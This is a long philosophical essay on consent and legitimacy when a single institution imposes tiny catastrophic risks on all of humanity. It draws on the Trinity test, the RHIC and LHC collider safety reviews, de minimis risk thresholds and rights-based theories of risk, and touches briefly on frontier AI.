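# Consent and legitimacy when one institution imposes tiny risks on all of humanity

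## Risks that one institution takes on behalf of everyone

A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, such as driving through a village or building a chemical plant beside a river. A few are global risk impositions, meaning that the possible harm would fall on everyone, including people in places that had no say. The clearest examples come from physics. More than once, a single laboratory or government has had to decide whether to run an experiment that might end life on Earth if a hypothesis its own scientists thought very unlikely turned out to be true. Physicists and philosophers have since argued about what could give anyone the right to make such a decision, and the argument has recently spread to artificial intelligence.

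### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, scientists from Los Alamos, the American wartime nuclear weapons laboratory, set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. Carr (2021), the laboratory's historian, recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that one of the physicists, Edward Teller, had suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire.

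The worry was that a bomb could ignite nitrogen, the main component of air. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a great deal of energy. If the fusing nitrogen heated the next layer of air faster than the heat could escape, the burning would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists therefore compared the energy that fusion adds with the energy that hot air loses as radiation, and found that the losses were larger. Hans Bethe, who went on to head the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. In a 1982 interview quoted in the magazine Nautilus, he said that he had not believed the idea "from the first minute", and Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* quotes him calling it "absolute nonsense" nine years later. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are a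 little more guarded. They write that Bethe's estimates were reassuring, but that the physicists could not call ignition impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified report. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of an experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, emphasizes this closing sentence because the test went ahead regardless. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that the three men wrote the report in the year after the test, so the people who decided in July 1945 could not have read it. They had earlier calculations, which were probably no more conclusive than the later report. Häggström's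 point therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that the people in charge had good reason to think the world would not end but no proof.

People often feel sure of something but still want it checked when the stakes are high. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. Somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, and he says no. His evidence hasn't changed, but the higher stakes give him reason to take seriously a doubt he could sensibly have ignored a minute earlier. In the same way, Bethe could think atmospheric ignition was nonsense and his colleagues could still want the calculations checked again.

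One figure survives for the risk that would have stopped the tests, but it is poorly supported. Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would have stopped them had the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2002) finds no calculation that would yield such a figure. Bethe, whom Kent asked through an intermediary, thought that Compton had made it up. But Compton never corrected the account, and Kent infers from this that he did regard a risk of about that size as the limit of what was acceptable. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes Compton as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance". By the time of the test, Germany had surrendered. The reason for the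 date was diplomatic. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he met Stalin at Potsdam.

Four men held the formal decision on whether to fire the first atomic bomb. *Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976), the test director's own account, names them as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos; General Thomas Farrell; the meteorologist Jack Hubbard; and Bainbridge himself. They were to decide half an hour before the test, and any one of them could call it off. By then they were worrying about the weather, because rain would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding country. The possibility that the test would end the world had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi was offering bets on it.

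Nobody outside the project knew there was a decision to make. According to Carr, even the builders of the test site did not know its purpose. The army had two false press statements ready, one about an exploding ammunition dump and another, for use if fallout forced an evacuation, about a dump that contained gas shells. The day after the test, newspapers across the region printed the official story of an explosives accident.

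### Two colliders

Half a century later, particle colliders raised the same kind of question in public. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was built to smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people worried that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a tiny lump of a hypothetical material called strange matter. If such lumps could exist, carried a negative charge and lasted long enough to settle into ordinary matter, they would attract nuclei, fuse with them and grow until they consumed the planet.

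Two groups of physicists, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar, reviewed the danger. Both gave theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Both also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing violent nuclear collisions for billions of years. If dangerous strangelets were easy to make, the Moon would have been destroyed long ago, and stars would be turning into strange matter often enough for astronomers to notice. The two groups used the Moon's survival and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper limits on the probability of catastrophe.

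Busza's group at first described most of its limits as comfortable. After Kent objected that they were not, the group withdrew the reassurance in a second version, which said "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". It now rested its case on the theoretical arguments, which Kent accepts as a defensible position. But Kent's understanding is that the US government had authorized the experiments based on the first version, and as far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven asked for authorization again. In October 2002 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. Theoretical physicists and administrators had set the standard by which Brookhaven judged the risk acceptable, without the involvement of representatives of the public or professional risk analysts.

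CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took a similar approach with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Dar's group had looked at ALICE, the heavy-ion experiment planned there, and thought its own limits inadequate for that machine. CERN had physicists study the matter, and in 2008, the year the collider first started up, its LHC Safety Assessment Group published a reassuring report. The cosmic-ray argument had to be revised, because whatever a cosmic ray produces on striking the Earth flies on at great speed, whereas a collider might produce something slow enough to stay behind. The physicists therefore relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast particles too. A committee of scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the findings. CERN itself approved the collider, under the mandate its member states had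 given it by treaty.

Neither laboratory asked the public for permission, and both would presumably have found the idea odd, since their physicists thought the true risk was zero. But Hansson observes that for outsiders who cannot check the physics, the chance that the experts are mistaken may well be the larger part of the risk. The upper limit those experts calculate does not include this chance.

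### Consent, authorization and legitimacy

Häggström's paper opens with a taxi driver who comes to a bridge that has started to lift and asks the passengers whether to try to jump it. A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If the passengers say yes, they have given actual consent, meaning that they really agreed, knew what was at stake and were free to refuse. If one passenger's refusal is enough to stop the driver, each passenger also has an individual veto.

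Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under stated conditions, though nobody has asked them. Humanity could be said to have accepted the risk at Trinity only in this sense, and whether it did depends heavily on the conditions. It matters whether the imagined people know of Bethe's calculations, and whether they are Americans hoping for a quick end to the war or residents of Hiroshima.

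Authorization is permission that a body gives on behalf of a group for which it is entitled to decide. The US government authorized RHIC, and Americans can at least vote that government out. But it was not entitled to decide for people in Peru or Indonesia, who would have died in the same catastrophe. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide, whether or not the decision is a good one.

"Should they have done it?" can mean either "Was the risk worth taking, given the odds and the possible benefit?" or "Was this institution entitled to take it?" The two questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. If every passenger in a taxi agrees to let the driver attempt a dangerous jump, the driver has their permission, but the jump is still foolish. A physicist who secretly ran an experiment with a negligible risk and a very valuable result might have made the same choice a world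 parliament would have made, and still have had no right to make it for the world.

Compton's three in a million, if he said it, was an answer to how small the risk had to be, but it left open why he should have been the one to decide. Kent also asks mainly how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may proceed. But he complains too that the threshold has so far depended on the personal criteria of whichever scientists were consulted, and a better threshold would not by itself remove that complaint. The fact that the atmosphere did not burn settles neither question, because the people who decided did not know the outcome in advance and still exposed everyone else to the risk.

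### Eight thousand expected deaths

The arithmetic is short. Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Häggström takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. At today's population, Compton's three in a million would mean 24,000 expected deaths.

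For one person, the same risk raises the chance of dying by one in a million, which is roughly what a driver in a rich country accepts on an ordinary trip of a few hundred kilometres. Objecting to so small an increase can seem fussy, yet not objecting can seem monstrous when the same act is described by the number of deaths expected across humanity. The word "risk" can refer to either figure. Hansson notes that engineers commonly use it for the probability of a bad event, while in professional risk analysis its standard meaning is the probability multiplied by the severity.

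Much of the later dispute is about which of the two numbers matters, and both can be challenged. The figure of 8,000 deaths describes no outcome that could happen, because either nobody dies or everybody does. Hansson gives a contrasting example of a chemical that raises the leukaemia rate among a thousand exposed people from 1.0 to 1.5%. About five of them will fall ill because of it, and those five exist even though nobody can identify them. Philosophers distinguish judging an act ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, from judging it ex post, by how they fare once it is known, and in the global case the two perspectives differ about as much as they can. Häggström does not base a prohibition on the multiplication alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses, but he does think the result deserves very serious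 weight.

Judging a decision by the risk it adds for each person also has a weakness, because it considers only one decision at a time. If a thousand institutions each impose a one-in-a-million risk on everybody, and each considers its addition trivial, every person faces a risk of about one in a thousand and the expected deaths total 8 million. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because the driver chose the trip and wanted to get somewhere.

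### Where the positions part

People who judge a risk by each person's chance of dying tend to think that below some threshold it is de minimis, meaning small enough to ignore, and that nobody needs permission to impose it. Their opponents reply that a person's life is hers to risk, so even a one-in-a-million chance of killing her requires her consent. They then have to explain how anything large could be built if any of 8 billion people may refuse. Some writers would accept compensation in place of consent. Others think that imposing risks can be fair when people exchange them, as drivers do when they accept the risks of each other's driving and all benefit from having cars. This argument is harder to apply to a particle collider, because it is less clear what a farmer in Peru gets in exchange for the risk. Another group looks for authorization from a national electorate or some consultation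 of the whole world. Many of them appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

These positions differ on whether risks to different people may be added up, and on whether someone else's agreement can replace one's own. Future generations are a problem for all of them, because an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) would harm people who do not yet exist and so cannot be asked, compensated or given a vote.

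The positions were also developed with very small probabilities in mind. Häggström puts the current risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, in the double-digit percentages, and acknowledges that others will contest this. At 10%, expected deaths would be 800 million and each person's added risk would be one in ten, so the choice between the two numbers would no longer make much difference.

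## The view that a small enough risk needs no permission

Anyone who drives to a shop, burns wood in a stove or goes to work with a cough slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die that day. They can't ask the strangers for permission first, because they don't know who the strangers will be. If people needed the agreement of everyone they exposed to any risk, ordinary life would stop. So nobody needs permission to impose a risk below some level, and that includes a laboratory running an experiment.

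Most people already live by something like this view. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith says that if he found an ingredient missing while cooking, he would treat the risk of a fatal car accident in going out to buy it as de minimis. The term comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Mathematicians have held a similar view about probability. Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century scholar Antoine Cournot, is that a very improbable event is practically certain not to happen. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) counts Émile Borel and Ronald Fisher among the principle's supporters.

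Even strict moral theories have a use for a risk threshold. A rule that absolutely forbids killing seems to forbid driving too, since every trip carries some chance of killing someone. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that such theories can guide people in risky situations if they permit ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting one. A patient who accepts a serious risk of side effects because the medicine is worth it has considered that risk, whereas a de minimis risk is left out of the deliberation altogether. Neither idea involves permission, since someone could hold that a risk deserves careful thought and still deny that she has to ask anyone about it. The argument from smallness therefore needs a further premise, that a risk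 too trivial to think about is also too trivial to ask about. That premise seems reasonable, but it is harder to say whether a risk to everyone alive can ever be that trivial.

### Where the line goes for individuals

Proposed thresholds vary widely. Some writers have called any probability below 1 in 10,000 de minimis, and one in a million is a common suggestion. The philosopher Martin Peterson, whose work Lundgren and Stefánsson build on, thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Any exact number looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a risk of 1.00001 in a million should matter if one in a million does not. Peterson replies that the limit is vague, like the limits of many useful concepts, but that there are still clear cases on both sides.

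Other writers have tried to define negligible risk without a numerical threshold. One proposal is to ignore artificial risks no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon, are dangerous. Another is to ignore risks whose effects scientists could never detect, but then a chemical's victims would count for less wherever the disease it causes was already common, because extra cases would be harder to detect.

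British regulators have nevertheless had to choose figures. Kent reports that, for solid nuclear waste, the UK National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to health below 1 in 100,000, and to continue trying to reduce it until it fell below 1 in a million. The figures applied to the people most at risk because of where or how they lived, typically a group of a few to a few hundred.

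The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace hazards in Britain, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with sites where a major accident could happen, tells operators to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, they must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. They must still manage risks in the lowest band, called "broadly acceptable", but can usually do so by following established good practice, provided it is up to date. HSE has a separate diagram for societal risk, which covers accidents that could kill many people at once.

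The public had some say in this framework, which goes back to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. As HSE recounts, Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and he recommended publishing a document on which the public, experts and Parliament could comment. HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* records that most of the consultation comments were favourable. An operator below the line does not have to ask each neighbour for permission, partly because a public body with authority over them both drew the line after asking for views. No such body had drawn a line for the risk of destroying the Earth when Brookhaven and CERN needed one.

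### From 120 deaths to one chance in a million billion

Kent tested the collider reviews against ordinary risk policy. Dar's group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate its main limit for RHIC, a chance of less than 2 in 100 million that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. For one person this is a tiny risk, which Kent compares to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Averaged over the ten years, the limit is about 500 times lower than the Radiological Protection Board's figure of one in a million.

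He then multiplies it by the world's population at the time:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

This is an upper limit, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. But if someone offers a limit as sufficient reassurance, he thinks the right test is whether one would still go ahead if the true risk were as high as the limit.

Kent bases his comparison between a remote chance of killing everyone and 120 certain deaths on two principles from risk analysis. Losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one, and a gamble that could end in catastrophe is at least as bad as its average result. If both hold, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thinks RHIC clearly would never have received political authorization if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would set the limit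 below ten certain deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population.

Kent argues that to call a risk negligible, one would have to show that the expected deaths are well below one, which means a probability far below about 1 in 6 billion. The comparison with radiation policy gives a much stricter figure. The accidents that the waste rules cover would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as representative. The rules therefore tolerate at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the world's 6 billion people gives slightly less than 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Kent concludes that consistency would require the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be much lower than this. His figure does not count future generations, and including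 them would make it stricter still. The limit from Dar's group, taken per year, is about two million times higher than Kent's figure.

The 120 is harder to dismiss than the 10<sup>15</sup>. The radiation rules limit the risk to the people most exposed, and the figures Kent quotes don't show that the Board would have set a lower limit for each person if more people had been exposed. Someone who reads the rules as limiting each individual's risk can say that the collider easily met them. Kent reads them as limiting expected deaths, which is the point his opponents dispute. HSE's separate treatment of societal risk gives him some support, because it shows that regulators don't consider individual risk alone, but his number doesn't follow from it.

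People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed another standard, the "asteroid test". The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year, and perhaps one such impact in ten would kill everyone. Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year. This is a version of the appeal to natural risks, and Kent objects that a natural danger does not entitle anybody to add an avoidable one. Everyone alive will very probably die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

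In 2015 Kent corrected an error in his paper. Earlier versions, including the published one, gave twice the most pessimistic limit implied by the work of Busza's group. The corrected limit is a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to up to 60,000 expected deaths. The correction does not affect the 120 deaths or the radiation comparison, which come from other figures.

The same note suggests how Busza's group came to call such weak limits comfortable. The group had calculated that if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which makes the Moon's survival look like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving anyway.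 Its survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster but does little to rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### Small chances and many people

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, had already argued that whether a small chance can be ignored depends on how many people it affects. In *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a philosophy journal, he grants that worrying about a one-in-a-million risk to a single person's life may be irrational. But most of us believe a nuclear engineer would not be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people, because the large number roughly cancels the small probability. Parfit applies the same reasoning to voting. One estimate put the chance that a single vote would decide an American presidential election at 1 in 100 million, half the RHIC limit. With 200 million Americans affected, voting could still be worth the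 trouble.

Parfit also separates tiny chances from tiny effects. A tiny chance of death is a chance of something as bad as any other death, whereas it is at least plausible that a harm too small to notice is no harm. He thinks that even imperceptible effects matter, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony. If only one torturer acts, many people think he does nothing wrong, since he is not part of a group that together makes anyone noticeably worse off. An institution that imposes a single tiny risk can't claim the same excuse, because a single experiment could produce the whole catastrophe on its own. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we ought not to ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, although she finds his three main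 arguments "highly questionable".

If the threshold has to fall as the number of people rises, somebody must decide which people to count. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this problem defeats the whole idea of a threshold. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and towns of a thousand people treat such a risk as trivial. In each town there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone will die. But if 10,000 towns do this, they expose 10 million people, and at least one death is practically certain as long as the individual risks are independent, which no sensible rule would treat as trivial. The regulator could instead consider the whole population over time, together with every other chemical people are likely to introduce, but nobody can do that calculation, and a threshold was supposed to save regulators work.

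This argument does not transfer directly to a collider, because everyone shares the same risk and adding more towns does not make any death certain. But the risk does accumulate across years and experiments. Dar's group wrote that its main limit on the risk made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong, because a limit of 2 in 100 million per decade, repeated over 50 million decades, allows a high probability that the experiment destroys the Earth at some point.

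Dividing up a risk can also hide it. Smith describes a house with a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one type of asbestos and the same chance of containing another. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type but not the 1 in 10,000 chance of asbestos of either type. Physicists have considered several ways a collider might destroy the Earth, so a laboratory could get each one below the threshold while the total stayed above it.

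Smith replaces improbability with abnormality. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as a bus breakdown does and a bad hand at poker does not. Two abnormal outcomes taken together are no more normal than the less abnormal of them, so this avoids the asbestos problem. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal ones. Extreme levels of radon, for example, are both more dangerous and more abnormal than ordinary levels. A strangelet that destroyed the world would need about as special an explanation as anything could, so Smith's rule would allow a laboratory to leave that outcome out of its calculations.

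Their other objection is that if two playground paints are identical except that one carries a minute risk of cancer, the safer paint is better, and a rule that ignores the risk cannot explain why. Defenders answer that thresholds are useful in practice, a defence that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, attribute to the risk researchers Aven and Seif. This is a fair point about an inspector with hundreds of minor hazards to assess. But laboratories rarely have to decide whether to run an experiment that might destroy the Earth, and they have time to think about it when they do.

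### When the safety argument may be wrong

All these arguments take the calculated probability at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this is a mistake, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

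A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

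A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers deserve retraction, according to one statistical model. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The strangelet argument from Dar's group had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

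Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC after the collider had been running for five years. They pointed out that Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were constantly being destroyed, anyone able to consider the question would live on one that had survived. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so fixing the mistake did not reveal a larger danger.

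That result bears on the weakest part of the argument, the chance of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that only 1 in 10,000 comparable arguments contains a serious error. The chance of disaster given an error would then have to be below 0.15%, and they call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist might disagree, because a mistake in a calculation about cosmic rays would not make strange matter stable or give its lumps a negative charge. But the threshold view requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable way to derive one from that reply.

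The problem is much worse for Kent's standard. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, meeting the standard would require the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 1 in 100 billion. It is hard to imagine a safety report that could establish this. Anyone who accepts the standard and requires proof that a risk meets it would probably have to conclude that no global risk with a known mechanism, however far-fetched, can be shown to be small enough to ignore.

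### Would this forbid everything?

Critics of expected values think this conclusion shows that the reasoning is flawed. If any probability above zero counts, and the stakes can grow without limit, then a far-fetched possibility can outweigh any ordinary benefit. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens some enormous harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can threaten something bad enough for the expected loss to exceed the value of the wallet.

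Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils but less well for RHIC, because physicists had described a specific way the experiment could destroy the Earth and nobody had described a comparable way that not running it could.

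But Kent weakens his strictest figure by conceding that an experiment in basic physics has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that this chance may not be small compared with 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. At such tiny probabilities, there is as much reason to count remote benefits as remote disasters. Kent replies that benefits could justify taking the risk without making it negligible. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks a small enough risk needs no permission. Once the case for an experiment depends on its benefits, somebody has to weigh them against a risk to everyone, and the size of the risk does not determine who that should be.

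A more thorough reply is to follow Cournot and give extremely small probabilities no weight. Ord and colleagues say they can avoid the dispute over how to combine probabilities and stakes, because a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss whether or not one is risk-averse. Their argument does not cover people who discount tiny probabilities to zero, the same people who would have let RHIC proceed without further thought. Discounting avoids the mugger but runs into the problems with dividing up risks and with the two playground paints. Neither side has an answer that most decision theorists accept.

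Whether a tiny risk needs permission matters little when the people who study a danger consider it likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he might accept a risk as high as 2%, so he is not relying on a de minimis threshold.

The collider physicists had a better reply, that there was no risk to measure. Busza's group held that theory alone firmly excluded a strangelet catastrophe, and Kent agrees that the risk is precisely zero if current understanding is correct. For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several arguments so that a mistake in one would not undermine the conclusion. Any black holes the LHC made should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already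 have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays and survived. If they are stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or such black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues accept that the combined argument is much stronger than any one of its parts, but they still think further analysis was needed before CERN proceeded.

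Probably the best defence of the colliders is that a disaster cannot happen, which does not depend on a risk threshold. But outsiders have to take the physicists' word for it. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who thought RHIC was safe, admitted that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, was not enough to calm fears of total disaster. Kent proposes agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone plans a particular experiment, and including experts with no stake in it in the debate.

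## The view that exposing people to risk requires their consent

Some philosophers think an institution should get people's consent before exposing them to risk, since a person's life is hers to risk whatever the odds. They often argue from medicine, where consent is already required, and want the same requirement to apply elsewhere. A doctor who gave a patient a drug without asking, because the odds were excellent, would do something wrong even if the patient recovered. Kent's proposal would bring independent experts into decisions about global risks, but it would not require the consent of the people at risk.

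### Why doctors have to ask

Informed consent is actual consent from someone who can decide for herself. During the twentieth century it replaced an older ethic in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. In research, the rule was a response to abuses such as the Nazis' experiments, after which the Nuremberg Code stated that the "voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), the requirement lets a single patient with no medical training veto some treatments, even against the will of many experts.

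The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects people from overconfident doctors and ambitious researchers. But protection can't explain why a doctor must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion that would save her life. Many writers therefore appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own plans. But if a patient refuses an operation because she has misunderstood the facts, her decision is hardly autonomous, yet doctors still may not force the operation on her. Her refusal counts even though agreement based on the same mistake would not. Public trust in doctors explains part of the rule, but a doctor who secretly gave a patient a drug would wrong her even if nobody could trace it.

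The argument from protection applies poorly to colliders, since physicists can judge the danger of strangelets better than the public can. The argument from autonomy applies better, because physicists have no special expertise in what is worth risking a life for. But if an uninformed refusal counts, people who have misunderstood the physics could stop a safe experiment.

The medical rule also has limits. It covers substantial interventions, so a doctor probably doesn't need to ask before looking at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk. It can also be overridden when a refusal would put other people in serious danger. A laboratory might claim the first exception for a tiny risk, and a government trying to prevent a disaster might claim the second.

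### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

People have a right not to be killed, but most acts that impose risk kill nobody. Moral philosophers often avoid the problem of risk by discussing cases like the runaway trolley, in which everyone knows who will die. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, praises a book by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek for taking risk seriously.

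The boldest proposal is that people have a right against every risk of harm that others might impose on them. Steigleder (2012) recounts in *Risk and Rights* that Judith Jarvis Thomson tentatively proposed this "risk thesis" and discussed it critically, and that David McCarthy based his theory on it. McCarthy thinks the thesis need not have absurd results, provided that rights are not absolute. Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Someone who breaks a stranger's window to rescue a child infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because he has a good enough reason. On this view, a laboratory that imposes a one-in-a-billion risk on everyone infringes the rights of 8 billion people and owes a justification, which it may or may not have.

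The legal philosopher Stephen Perry doubts that a risk by itself harms anyone. Suppose that a toxin in a factory makes a quarter of the exposed workers seriously ill. Perry argues that, at least in a deterministic world, each worker either has the bodily traits that let the toxin cause illness or lacks them. The 25% figure describes the group and the limits of our knowledge, and it doesn't change what happens to a worker who lacks the traits. Claire Finkelstein, by contrast, counts the risk as a harm in its own right. In a case that Steigleder adapts from her, an airline lets a full plane take off with technical defects, and each passenger seems worse off for being on it even if it lands safely. Perry later qualified his view because a toxin can leave lasting changes that make a worker more prone to illness.

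Perry and Oberdiek both think that a risk can infringe a right without being a harm. Perry argues that a strong interest in not being harmed brings with it a secondary interest in not being put in danger. Oberdiek compares risks to traps, which leave a person fewer places where she can safely walk, whether or not she knows about them. Steigleder objects that a worker exposed to a toxin to which she is immune has lost no safe option. Roadworks also restrict where people can walk, but they infringe nobody's rights if the holes are visible and fenced off, so a trap matters because of the danger of falling into it.

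His own argument relies on a story in which Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith still should not have done it. People have to act on what they can reasonably assume at the time, and Smith had to assume that the pistol might be loaded.

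Perry's view fits RHIC unusually well. Dangerous strangelets are either possible or impossible, and if they are impossible, the collider never brought anyone closer to death. The pistol case shows that this doesn't settle whether Brookhaven should have asked for consent. But Smith had not checked the magazine, while the physicists had studied the danger in detail. Steigleder counts only a real or "realistic" possibility of harm as a risk, so a physicist who thinks dangerous strangelets are unrealistic can agree with him about rights and still see no need to ask anyone. An outsider who can't check the physics has no such assurance, and is like someone who doesn't know whether the pistol is loaded.

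### A veto for everyone

A right against risk seems to forbid nearly everything. Samuel Scheffler discussed this problem in a 1985 essay on the role of consent in making risky activity legitimate, and Robert Nozick had raised similar difficulties a decade earlier. Steigleder cites Scheffler among those who saw that such a right, if unqualified, would drastically restrict freedom of action and require fundamental changes to society. Others concluded that a moral theory based on rights cannot solve the problem.

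Unanimous consent is unattainable even for very popular projects. Suppose each of 8 billion people has only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of everyone else. The expected number of refusals is eight, and the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 3,000. In practice far more people would refuse, some for reasons unrelated to the risk.

Steigleder tries to save the right by limiting it. A person has a right that others not expose her to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. He uses the term F-risks, for freedom, for risks that people may impose without consent because a general ban on them would restrict people too much. Examples are the risk of passing on a cold and the risk of spilling coffee on a borrowed book that the reader can afford to replace. F-risks also include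 the risks of more dangerous activities that a careful person can control, such as driving. All other risks are W-risks, for well-being, and people may impose them only with a special justification.

Under this scheme, the exemption for drivers does not extend to a laboratory, because Steigleder counts risks that could affect a great many people as W-risks even if they appear controllable. He accepts a W-risk if it meets one of three conditions. The first is that the people affected consent explicitly and individually. The second is that the risk protects someone's more important rights, as in an emergency. The third is that the risk is an unavoidable part of a social practice that protects everyone from greater dangers, in which case society must help those who are harmed. Criminal courts are an example of such a practice, since they sometimes convict innocent people but protect people's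 rights overall.

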